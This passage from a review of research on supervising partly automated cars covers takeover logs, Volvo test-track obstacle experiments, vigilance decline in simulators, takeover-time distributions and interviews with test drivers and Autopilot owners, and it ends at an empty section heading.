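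About 60% of these takeovers were routine, involving a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a red light or stop sign. The researchers set these aside, along with unclear cases, and kept 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle. The sorting took judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the originals 79% of the time.

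Staged tests usually time a driver's response from an alert, but many of these takeovers happened without one. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the automation disengaged, typically less than a tenth of a second before. The driver's action probably caused many of these disengagements.

Wang and Zhou then measured time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the next five seconds than in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

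It would be easy to read this as evidence that drivers took over too late, but some of it follows from the physics of braking. If $s$ is the gap, $c$ the closing speed and $b$ the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, then

$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

Time to collision starts to rise only when the driver's braking, $b$, exceeds $c^2/s$, where $c$ is the closing speed and $s$ is the gap between the cars. Suppose a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so that the time to collision is five seconds, and the car ahead holds its speed. The driver must brake at more than 2 metres per second squared for time to collision to start rising, but just over 1 is enough to avoid a collision. A driver who brakes at 1.5 therefore avoids a collision, although time to collision falls at first.

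The gap keeps shrinking until the two cars are travelling at the same speed. If the driver in the example brakes at 4 metres per second squared, this takes 2.5 seconds and shortens the gap by another 12.5 metres.

Typical margins in the recordings were also comfortable. Among takeovers with a vehicle ahead and a closing gap, the median lowest time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before disengagement to 8.7 seconds after it. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts eased within five seconds, meaning the car stopped closing on the vehicle ahead or regained its earlier time to collision for at least a second. Still, anyone who scores takeovers from a log that ends at disengagement would often miss the most dangerous moment.

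Few of the takeovers looked urgent. Time to collision fell below two seconds in 142 of the 3,662 takeovers with a usable measurement, or about 4%. The researchers also reviewed 749 takeovers with small safety margins, unusual motion or a strong response from the driver. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path. In 97 of the 323, the video showed the vehicle ahead, but the recorded tracking data omitted it, included it late or didn't match the video. Drivers may well have needed to intervene in these 97 cases, though the data can't show whether the factory system itself had failed to detect the vehicle.

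Wang and Zhou also examined what might prompt a driver to take over. They fitted a model to drivers' braking after takeovers, in which drivers brake harder as looming (the closing speed divided by the gap) increases. In the example above, looming is 0.2 per second. They used the model to estimate what a human driver would have done in each second of automated driving before the takeover. A takeover was more likely when the automated car produced more looming than the modelled driver would have allowed. Each additional 0.01 per second raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%.

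This suggests that drivers tend to step in when the car brakes later than they would. However, the measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, raising a standard accuracy score from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five drivers accounted for about a quarter of the takeovers in the main version of this analysis, but the link between looming and takeovers was slightly stronger without them.

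### Attempts to predict takeovers

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes recordings of the cabin as well as the road, unlike Wang and Zhou's dataset, which has no video of the driver. It had 129 hours of driving when it was released in April 2026 and 204.9 hours, from 173 drivers, within three months. The automation was on for about 81 hours, or 49% of the time the cars were moving.

BATON is also a benchmark that tests how well software models recognise or predict takeovers. It uses 162.1 hours of driving that contain 1,793 takeovers. If the share of automated driving in those hours is the same as in the rest of the dataset, drivers took over about once every two minutes of automation, so very few of the takeovers can have been needed to avert danger.

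Models recognised takeovers fairly well when their input included the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. When the researchers removed that data and cut the recording off before the driver acted, every model scored close to chance, even though the input still included video, vehicle speed, distance to the car ahead and other data.

One explanation is that most takeovers are a matter of preference. No camera can show that a driver is about to decide to pass a slow truck or wants to steer for a while. The models might do better on urgent takeovers alone, but the benchmark pools urgent and routine ones. Also, 96% of the benchmark's transitions come from a single assistance configuration, so the result might differ for other systems.

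If software could reliably predict when most drivers would take over, researchers could look for missed interventions by finding moments when a driver did not take over and checking the video for danger. BATON's results suggest that this isn't possible yet, at least with general-purpose takeover predictions.

### Whether drivers stay vigilant

The MIT team found timely responses in every tricky situation, while most glance studies found that drivers looked away for longer under automation. Differences in who took part explain some of this, but probably not much. Wang and Zhou describe Morando's research as derived from the same MIT data collection, so the most direct conflict is between two analyses of one project. The Mercedes employees, a very different group, also looked away for longer.

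Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. A driver who looks at a screen for three seconds on an empty, straight highway, then looks up well before the next junction, would appear inattentive in a glance study and vigilant in the MIT study. Cooper's finding that drivers used automation less in difficult conditions also supports the idea that they adjust to what they can foresee.

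This kind of adjustment helps less with a hazard that appears without warning. Suppose drivers spend 2% of their time in glances longer than two seconds, and a sudden hazard appears once every 10,000 miles. If the two are independent, they would coincide about once every 500,000 miles. That is more than four times the distance MIT recorded on Autopilot, so the recordings would probably contain no such case even if the glances were dangerous.

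These recordings probably contain few needed interventions of any kind. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the miss rate if reviewers had checked everything and found no misses, assuming one needed intervention every 1,000 miles. Hours are converted to miles at assumed average speeds of 65 miles per hour for Cooper's commuters and 40 for BATON.

| Recordings | Automated miles | Needed interventions | Upper bound on miss rate |
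|---|---|---|---|
| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | 112,500 | 113 | 2.6% |
| NHTSA | 70,384 | 70 | 4.2% |
| Cooper and colleagues | 8,100 | 8 | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues (BATON) | 3,200 | 3 | 63% |

The true rate of needed interventions is unknown, and it was probably higher for the early versions of Autopilot in the MIT study. But the assumed rate would have to be wrong by a large factor for the smaller datasets to provide much evidence about misses.

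Other evidence shows that some Autopilot drivers do fail to take over in time. In NHTSA's investigation, 59 Teslas hit something that had been visible for at least five seconds. The Drive quoted Elon Musk as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. The MIT result suggests that volunteers using an error-prone system rarely took over late, but it provides little support for the broader claim that drivers of partly automated cars stay vigilant. The glance studies give a reason to doubt that claim, but they can't show how often a long glance leads to a missed intervention.

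### Interventions that never came

Like California's disengagement reports, MIT's count and Wang and Zhou's dataset include only occasions when the automation switched off. They therefore usually omit cases in which a driver should have taken over but did nothing.

Suppose drivers need to intervene 1,000 times. They succeed 950 times and do nothing the other 50 times, none of which ends in a crash or a disengagement. A dataset of takeovers would contain only the 950 successes. A researcher who applied the rule of three to it would conclude that the miss rate was below about 0.32%, when it was 5%. Collecting more takeovers would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

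Late takeovers appear in such a dataset, because the automation eventually switches off. MIT's annotators could therefore have found slow responses, and their finding none is somewhat reassuring, but they had almost no chance of finding a driver who never responded.

Wang and Zhou acknowledge that calculating the probability of a takeover would require continuous recordings of driving. They did sample 1,268 stretches in which the car closed on a vehicle ahead and the automation stayed on, to compare with the takeovers. Researchers could review stretches like these to see whether the driver should have intervened. But the sample is too selective to give a rate, because it includes only stretches without driver input and at least a minute from any disengagement.

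The MIT, Virginia Tech and BATON projects recorded much more than takeovers, so their archives may already contain missed interventions. Reviewers could search all the automated driving for short times to collision, drifts out of the lane and red lights the car ran, whether or not the driver acted. BATON's cabin video would show where the driver was looking each time, but its owners release the raw footage only after strict screening, to protect drivers' privacy.

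Checking everything by hand would be slow. Showing that drivers miss no more than 1% of needed interventions takes about 300 needed interventions without a miss. If one is needed every 1,000 miles, that means 300,000 automated miles, or about 5,000 hours at 60 miles per hour. Cooper's coders needed about a year and a half for 297 hours, so 5,000 hours would take them about 25 years at the same pace. Software could find most of the close calls much faster, but it would have to work from the car's own sensors or cameras, and it might overlook the same stopped truck that the automation did.

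## Experiments on test tracks, on roads and in simulators

Experimenters can count the missed interventions that field recordings omit. They decide when the automation will fail, so they know how many times a driver needed to act, and they record drivers who do nothing as well as those who swerve. The resulting miss rate applies only to the staged situation, whose difficulty the experimenters choose.

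### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments on a Swedish test track. The researchers worked for Volvo Cars and recruited 106 of its employees, none of them test drivers or developers of automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo SUV that steered itself and followed another car at up to 43 miles per hour, with no other traffic. The automation drove almost flawlessly for 30 minutes. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, about three seconds before the participant's SUV would reach it. The object had also been briefly visible from a bend several seconds earlier.

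In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only short instructions to supervise, and the SUV braked for the obstacle by itself. Only one driver steered before the brakes came on. Eleven had looked away from the path ahead for more than eight seconds at some point in the drive, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. After the SUV had stopped, the experimenters asked that driver to press the brake, but the driver pressed the accelerator.

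The other 76 drivers had to avoid the obstacle themselves, because the SUV neither braked nor gave a warning. They had instructions to intervene whenever necessary and got reminders if they looked away for too long. Sixty of them had also taken a half-hour class, where they were told that the car did not detect objects on the road and saw a video of such a case. Half of the sixty had to keep their hands on the wheel.

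The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 39%. Among the trained drivers, 9 of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to.

According to Victor and his colleagues, the drivers saw the obstacle but crashed because they expected the car to deal with it. Of the 16 trained drivers who crashed, 11 said they had realized too late that they needed to act. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, and the others rated it at 3.8. Some explained their trust by how steadily the car had held its lane and its distance, though this was no evidence that it could detect a garbage bag.

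One earlier failure did not reliably make drivers alert. In the second experiment, the SUV drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and 6 of the 16 drivers did not stop it. Fifteen minutes later, 5 of the 16 hit the bag.

The setting may have inflated the crash rate, because participants had less reason to swerve than people in real traffic. A backup safety driver rode in the SUV, and some participants said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene.

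### Trust and late steering

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the 76 drivers and timed four responses: the first sign of surprise, hands on the wheel, steering and braking. Of the drivers who crashed, about a third never put a hand on the wheel, about half never began to steer, and none braked. Most of the drivers who avoided the obstacle steered around it without braking.

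The 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car showed surprise at about the same time as the 26 who reported low trust, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But they steered later, at a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust group. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels about 16 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds. All 21 crashes happened in the high-trust group, involving 46% of its drivers. With only 26 drivers, the low-trust group's true crash rate could still be as high as 11%.

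The link between trust and crashing is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it because drivers rated their trust after the event. Drivers who had just hit a garbage bag had a reason to say they had trusted the car.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake waits until a hazard looms larger before acting. They also cite an analysis of where the same drivers looked during the preceding half-hour. It found that about 70% of those who later crashed had paid little attention to the road, so inattention may also have contributed. A driver who looks up in time to see a hazard may still not have watched the car long enough to judge what it will do.

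Groups of 30 are too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that a rule to keep hands on the wheel made no difference. The crash counts are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 16 percentage points in the crash rate to an increase of about 29. The rule might also help more with other failures, such as the car suddenly steering the wrong way, which a driver already holding the wheel could resist by reflex.

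More recent evidence also suggests that drivers see hazards in time but act late. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) compares manual driving with partial automation in a simulator. Automation had no consistent effect on how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, such as a pedestrian approaching the road. But they began to respond significantly later under automation, with less time left before a collision.

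Drivers do better when they can foresee the failure. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 participants to recognize the situations in which the automation would predictably fail. They put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner in those situations than when the automation failed unpredictably. This fits the MIT recordings, in which Autopilot users anticipated most of the tricky situations they met. The Volvo drivers had learned that their car could not detect objects, but they had little time to use that knowledge once the car in front swerved.

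### The same obstacle with a warning

In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) repeated the test but added a request to take over. A group of 33 drivers rode in a car that appeared to drive itself completely, but a hidden driver in the back seat controlled it. They could read or use a phone. Either 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, a tone and a message prompted them to resume driving, and they had six seconds to hold down two buttons on the steering wheel. A voice then said, "Drive the car". Another 15 drivers steered throughout, while adaptive cruise control managed the speed.

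Nobody crashed. The table combines these results with the earlier ones:

| Driver's task | Obstacle | Request to take over | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise, hands free | Inflatable car | None | 3 of 15 |
| Supervise, hands free | Garbage bag | None | 9 of 31 |
| Supervise, hands on wheel | Inflatable car | None | 5 of 15 |
| Supervise, hands on wheel | Garbage bag | None | 4 of 15 |
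| Ride, free to read | Inflatable car | 9 seconds ahead | 0 of 17 |
| Ride, free to read | Inflatable car | 18 seconds ahead | 0 of 16 |
| Steer, with cruise control | Inflatable car | None | 0 of 15 |

Drivers who had been free to read a magazine crashed less often than drivers who had been watching the road. The most likely reason is that the request made it clear who was driving. Chance is a poor explanation, because if supervisors and riders had been equally likely to hit the inflatable car, all eight crashes would have fallen among the supervisors in only about one in 650 experiments. The true crash rate with a warning could still be as high as 9%.

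The behavior of the 15 drivers with cruise control also weakens the objection that the track was artificial. They knew they were in a test and still avoided the inflatable car, so an artificial setting alone doesn't make people drive into obstacles. The setting may matter more when the automation is on, since participants might assume that the experimenters had prepared the system for any obstacle they put in the road.

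A warning helps only if something detects the hazard early enough to give one. The test-track experimenters had placed the obstacle themselves, so they knew when to ask the driver for help. In the fatal Tesla and Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated, the cars gave no useful warning of what they were about to hit.

Take-over requests also work reasonably well on public roads. In *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues report that every participant switched off the automation within 10 seconds of being asked. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 290 metres in that time. Drivers' responses were more closely linked to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had.

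Researchers can also learn from road drives without staging any events. Banks and colleagues (2018) saw some drivers of partly automated cars fail to activate a function or misunderstand the system despite the information on the display. Wilson and colleagues saw participants leave important parts of the driving to automation that they wrongly believed was on. An obstacle test would not reveal this error if the experimenters made sure that the automation was on. But observed drives, like the naturalistic recordings, usually include too few situations that require intervention to estimate a miss rate.

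### Attention over a 40-minute drive

The Volvo tests put one obstacle at the end of each drive, so they can't show how supervision changes during a drive. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked participants to watch for hazards during 40 minutes of simulated automated driving. By the end they detected 30% fewer hazards than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), and reacted more slowly to those they detected. If a driver detected 90% of hazards at first, a 30% fall would reduce that to 63% and raise the share missed from 10% to 37%.

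Psychologists call this a vigilance decrement and have long observed it in other tasks that involve watching for rare signals. It appeared here within 40 minutes, whereas AVSC suggests that test drivers take a break after two hours.

Rice University's *Warning* (2019) and KTTZ, a radio station, describe a follow-up with 60 licensed drivers. The drivers did not have to touch the wheel or pedals. They watched for vehicles stopped at intersections and had to tell which ones stuck out into their lane and which had stopped safely. Their accuracy fell by 7% to 21% over 40 minutes, according to New Atlas.

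The researchers give two explanations for the decline. DeLucia told New Atlas that people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. Greenlee told KTTZ that the task's high demands on attention caused it. If he is right, supervisors need shorter stints and easier monitoring, but if the problem is complacency, a rested supervisor may do no better. The 2018 results somewhat favour Greenlee's explanation, because participants rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, and people who have stopped doing a task don't usually describe it that way. The two explanations could apply to different drivers.

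*Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), however, found that the time participants had spent looking away affected neither how often nor how fast they detected imminent hazards. Participants looked away for varying lengths of time and then pressed a hand-held button if the road ahead contained a hazard. But this task did not require them to judge whether the car would respond, which the Volvo drivers who crashed had mostly misjudged.

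### How long takeovers take

Many more experiments measure takeover time, usually the time from a request to take over until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to switch off the automation. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. Average times were mostly between one and four seconds. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when the request included a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a phone or other device or doing another visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

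Drivers also took over faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. An owner whose car has not needed help for months lacks this practice, so average takeover times that include second and third attempts are probably shorter than that owner's would be.

Takeover times vary widely when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, timed 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed would travel between 60 and 800 metres. Drivers with another task were slower and varied more. The slowest responses show how long a driver may take if a request doesn't seem urgent, but they are not failures, because these drivers had no reason to hurry.

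The spread matters more than the mean because crashes come from the slowest drivers. Takeover times have a long right tail, meaning that a few are much longer than the rest, and a log-normal distribution is a convenient way to represent this. If a driver has $b$ seconds before a collision, the share of drivers who take longer than that is

$$P(T > b) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln b - \mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

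where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of takeover time and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take two groups of drivers who both average three seconds, one with a standard deviation of one second and the other of two. With seven seconds available, 0.3% of the first group and 4.5% of the second would be too late, a sixteenfold difference that the averages hide.

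Drivers also need some of the seven seconds for braking. To stop in time, a driver travelling at 65 miles per hour who brakes at 7 metres per second squared must start within about 4.9 seconds of the request. About 5% of the first group and 13% of the second would take longer than that.

In the meta-analysis, conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread. Holding a phone therefore probably does more harm than its effect on the average suggests, because it slows the typical driver and also makes the longest times longer. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual times can be much longer than the means they analysed, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

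### Why a quick response can be a bad one

A driver can switch off the automation in one second without having understood the road ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2013 simulator study by Gold and others in which drivers had five or seven seconds to deal with a hazard after being asked to take over. Compared with people driving manually, they had problems such as leaving the lane, steering late, and braking or swerving two to three times as hard. Waymo's test driver in Mountain View also took over in good time but then hit a motorcyclist.

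A slower takeover can be safer when the driver has more warning. Pipkorn and her colleagues cite a review that found each extra second of warning lengthens the average takeover by only 0.27 seconds, which leaves the driver about 0.73 seconds more to deal with the hazard. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the same pattern from the meta-analysis, in which drivers given more time take over more slowly and perform better. Ranking systems by takeover time alone would therefore favour those that give the least warning.

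### Announced failures and silent ones

One critic of this research, de Winter, co-authored the meta-analysis. In *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) argue that most takeover studies bear little resemblance to real automated driving. They note that 96% of the 129 studies took place in simulators and that 93% of the takeover times followed a request. Real test drivers mostly take over without a request, since humans initiated about three-quarters of the 159,840 disengagements in an analysis the paper cites.

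They also doubt that the most common scenario, a request seven seconds before a collision, makes sense. At 120 kilometres per hour (75 miles per hour), the car would have to detect the hazard 233 metres ahead. A car that could do this reliably could presumably brake for it too.

Critics say the seven seconds suit researchers because they make the task exciting but doable, whereas with less time some participants would crash and leave data that is hard to analyse. If the critics are right, researchers have been choosing scenarios that produce few misses, which partly explains the low crash rates in these studies. The Volvo tests avoid this problem because the researchers gave no warning and counted the crashes.

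Some simulator studies stage failures without warning the driver. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a study in which the car strayed into the oncoming lane on a bend, as the researchers had seen real systems do on a country road. But they also sent oncoming cars past at intervals, partly to keep participants attentive.

### Frequent failures and untested professionals

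Experiments also have to make failures frequent, whereas researchers think attention erodes because failures are rare. Eriksson and Stanton's participants got a request every 30 to 45 seconds, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. Volvo's drivers met an obstacle after about 22 miles. If the automation needed help once every 1,000 miles, reproducing that rate at the same speed would take 23 hours of driving per participant, or about 1,750 hours for 76 people.

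Volvo's experiment reduces this problem, because most drivers had seen no failure before the obstacle. But they had only half an hour's experience with the car. Longer experience could make owners trust it more, or could teach them where it fails. Sessions in the takeover studies averaged 51 minutes, including practice, which is also too short to show much about fatigue.

The 28% miss rate is very unlikely to apply to needed interventions in general. If MIT's Autopilot users had needed to intervene once every 1,000 miles and had failed as often as Volvo's drivers, they would have had about 31 collisions in 112,500 miles, but they had none. Volvo's figure applies to an especially hard case, in which a hazard appears suddenly, without a warning, after a long stretch of faultless driving. Such cases may account for a large share of fatal failures to intervene on the road, even if they are a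 small share of needed interventions.

None of this evidence comes from professional supervisors. Volvo excluded test drivers from both obstacle studies, and the participants in the vigilance experiments were students or ordinary licensed drivers. Training might make test drivers better at predicting what the automation will do, or months of uneventful shifts might make them worse. Developers could test this on a closed course, where instructors already inject faults during training. Because trainees expect those faults, a better test would use an inflatable obstacle that a test driver didn't expect, late in an ordinary shift.

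## Interviews and surveys of drivers and test drivers

The track and simulator experiments did not include professional supervisors, so most public information about how test drivers work comes from interviews and surveys. Interviews can also provide information that cameras and vehicle logs don't record, such as why a supervisor waited or whether they thought the automation was on.

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 test drivers from eight companies in China between March and July 2022. The drivers had done the job for six months to five and a half years, in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, spoke to six experienced bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus in Oxfordshire, England, in 2023. These drivers, whom the report calls safety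 operators, did all the normal work of a bus driver, including helping passengers, and also supervised the automation and decided when to use it.

### Attention and fatigue

Of the 26 Chinese test drivers, 24 said supervising took much more attention than driving. Few said their attention dropped, even over long periods, and some said it rose the longer they drove. One called the work "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired by the end of the day. The British operators reported no trouble concentrating, and all six said supervising the bus never bored them. They felt less tired than after an ordinary bus shift, partly because they handled no cash and had fewer passengers. A former driving examiner who tests robotaxis in Wuhan joked to Sixth Tone that his old job had made him much more nervous.

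These accounts are hard to reconcile with the simulator experiment in which people detected 30% fewer hazards by the end of a 40-minute drive. Working conditions may explain part of the difference. The Chinese drivers typically drove for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets. The British operators worked in pairs, swapped every hour or two and rested for a few minutes after each run. Their bus also made frequent mistakes, and Flower and colleagues suggest that this may have helped the operators supervise it better than they would have supervised a perfect one. The MIT team gave a similar explanation for the good record of the Autopilot drivers it studied.

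But neither study measured performance, and a supervisor can feel attentive and still miss hazards without knowing it, because people usually can't remember a hazard they didn't notice. Both groups also had reasons to sound attentive. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the sensitivity of the job may have deterred drivers from admitting lapses, though nine of the 26 had already left their jobs and had less reason to hide them. The British operators were keen to take part in the next stage of the trial when they were first interviewed.

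*Inside AV Safety* summarises interviews by the outsourcing company TaskUs with field operators, who take manual control when an automated vehicle needs it and help at the roadside. The operators described long waits that made it hard to stay alert, followed by sudden emergencies that they often had to resolve alone. Carscoops covered a video that appears to show a Tesla robotaxi safety driver asleep during a ride in the San Francisco Bay Area. A witness claimed that the driver fell asleep at least three times. One ride can't show how often test drivers fall asleep, but hardly any would volunteer in an interview that they had.

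### Pressure to wait

According to Chu and colleagues, companies that put safety first ask their test drivers to take over early, while those more interested in efficient testing and good data ask them to intervene less readily. One driver explained that if he took over as soon as something felt wrong, nobody would learn how the car would have behaved. In the United States, The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* relays a 2024 Business Insider report on Project Rodeo, a team of test drivers whom Tesla trained to push its software to its limits.

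Engineers can learn more from a late takeover than from an early one, so test drivers would have a reason to wait before taking over even if no state published disengagement counts. Waiting also leaves less room for error. At 30 miles per hour, the car travels about 13 metres during each second the driver waits.

Most of the Chinese drivers said they followed company guidance when the risk was low but ignored it in an emergency and acted on instinct. In a risky situation, 21 of the 26 would rather take control even if the automation might be right, so they probably make some needless takeovers, like the one that preceded Waymo's collision with a motorcyclist. Drivers also can't react instinctively to an emergency until they recognise it, and those who have learned to give the car more time may recognise it later. One driver admitted that, out of curiosity, he had occasionally let the car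 behave strangely on an empty road.

Knowing the automation's weaknesses didn't always help drivers. One driver's company had told him the radar often missed low objects, but he found it hard to use that knowledge when an obstacle suddenly appeared. Volvo's trained participants had the same difficulty with the garbage bag. Test drivers also have to relearn the car after each software update, and engineers often give them only a rough idea of what has changed. One driver nearly hit an obstacle after an engineer told him a fault was fixed.

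### Takeovers on the British buses

Operators in the British trial estimated from memory how often they took control. The first route was a 12-minute circuit of a business park with a 20-mile-per-hour limit. Three operators said they took control two to four times per circuit, or once every three to six minutes, not counting roadworks and places where they always had to drive manually. Another said he rarely did, except at roadworks or when the bus slowed unnecessarily for oncoming vehicles.

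The second route took about 40 minutes and included a 40-mile-per-hour road. One operator said the bus needed help perhaps once or twice per circuit, which would be once every 20 to 40 minutes. Operators also took over for reasons that had little to do with safety, either because they expected harsh braking that would upset passengers or because the bus was holding up traffic.

Operators took over less often for safety reasons on the second route, partly because the software had improved, but their trust had also grown. By the end of the first trial, one operator would let the bus veer off course until it started to cross the white line. The trainer had encouraged operators to relax and override the bus less often, although he had also told them to take control whenever they were in doubt.

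During the second trial, another operator described the bus going "up on the kerb" at a roundabout. He did not take over immediately because the bus usually corrected itself. He may have meant only that it came very close to the kerb. If it did mount the kerb, this was probably a missed intervention, and a pedestrian standing there could have been in serious danger. Flower and colleagues report that both routes ran without safety incidents or near misses. Interviews can therefore reveal possible misses that an incident record leaves out, if the supervisor noticed them and is willing to mention them.

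### Blame and working conditions

Chinese traffic law made test drivers responsible for violations even when the automation caused them. Their companies might compensate them for a fine, but could not restore the points on their licences. Eight of the 26 test drivers said their companies would punish or even fire them for an accident, and about two-thirds thought their company assigned responsibility unfairly. One pointed out that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for causing it, but that not taking over means failing at the job.

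Some companies accept full responsibility for a crash if the automation was driving without human interference. This gives a driver a reason to do nothing in the last second. The drivers who discussed this said they would intervene anyway, though one was not sure about his colleagues. Punishing accidents may make test drivers more careful, but it also discourages them from reporting close calls that nobody else saw.

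Test driving can cause injuries even without a collision. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes workplace injury records that TechCrunch examined. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking, and one driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days. Zoox's drivers described repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for nonexistent debris. Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators, and Zoox said its injuries were minimal compared with its test mileage. Both companies make a fair point about the injury rate, but a supervisor has little chance of stopping sudden braking before it causes whiplash.

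The people who manage supervisors may also have too much to do. Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* covers a lawsuit by a man who managed test operators in Houston from October 2024 to May 2025. He had to audit driving clips, ride along every week and handle safety incidents. He claims that he was responsible for 38 operators, about two and a half times the baseline of 15 per manager that a Tesla director had set. He also claims to have handled one crash while "physically asleep" and to have given the operator unsafe advice. These are allegations by someone in a dispute with Tesla. Before the Tempe crash, Uber rarely did the kind of review he describes.

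Remote operators have said very little in public about their work, and most of what is known comes from employers and critics. Sims reports in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* that Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing in early 2026 that many of its remote agents work abroad. Communication delays over such distances are a safety concern, but no one at the hearing reported how often an agent answers late or wrongly.

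### Why owners take over

In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and the beta version of Full Self-Driving. Users took over when they expected the car to fail, or when it steered erratically, chose the wrong lane or ran a red light. They also took over because they enjoyed driving, were in a hurry, had a nervous passenger, or felt embarrassed in front of other drivers.

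This variety fits the idea that the BATON models failed to predict takeovers because most takeovers are a matter of preference. Some owners gave fatigue or intoxication as a reason to switch off the beta system, perhaps because they, like most of the Chinese test drivers, found supervising harder than driving.

Nordhoff and De Winter list the reasons that came up at least five times, but don't say how many takeovers each reason caused. They based this analysis on questions about disengagements that had happened. Drivers would have had no particular reason to mention times when they should have taken over but didn't, so the answers, like takeover logs, can miss those cases.

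### What owners admit

In a companion study by Nordhoff and her colleagues, based on the same interviews, Autopilot users described several kinds of misuse: letting their minds wander, driving with their hands off the wheel, manipulating the wheel to make the car register them as attentive, and sleeping while the system was on. People seldom invent behaviour that makes them look irresponsible, so these admissions are good evidence that the misuse happens.

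A larger survey, *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* (Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues, 2021), suggests that the worst behaviour is rare. It kept 1,137 responses to an online questionnaire, though only about 600 to 700 people answered most of the questions about partial automation.

| Statement | Agree or strongly agree | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|
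| I monitor the car's performance most of the time | 88% | 5% |
| I always know when the car is in partly automated mode | 89% | 5% |
| I can trust my partly automated car | 77% | 10% |

About 1% of respondents said they rarely monitored the road under partial automation, and another 1% said they slept. Percentages this small are unreliable in an anonymous survey because a few careless or joking answers could account for them. More respondents reported texting, making calls and eating under partial automation than in manual driving. As Cooper's control days showed, some of this difference may come from drivers switching the automation on when driving is easy.

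The questionnaire probably encouraged respondents to say they paid attention. Before answering, they read a description of partial automation which stated that drivers must supervise the car and keep their eyes on the road.

The samples also lean towards enthusiasts. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited on Tesla forums and social media, and 91% of their interviewees were men. The 2021 survey drew respondents from Tesla charging stations, online groups and Toyota's employees. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) recruited 17 Full Self-Driving users through direct outreach and participants' contacts, because Reddit's rules made recruiting there difficult. Owners who follow every software update may understand the system's limits better than most, but may also trust it more.

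Surveys are better suited to learning what owners believe about their cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has surveyed owners who treat partly automated cars as self-driving. This belief matters even if an owner has never had a close call, because the Volvo drivers who hit the obstacle were those who expected the car to avoid it.

### Lapses that supervisors don't notice

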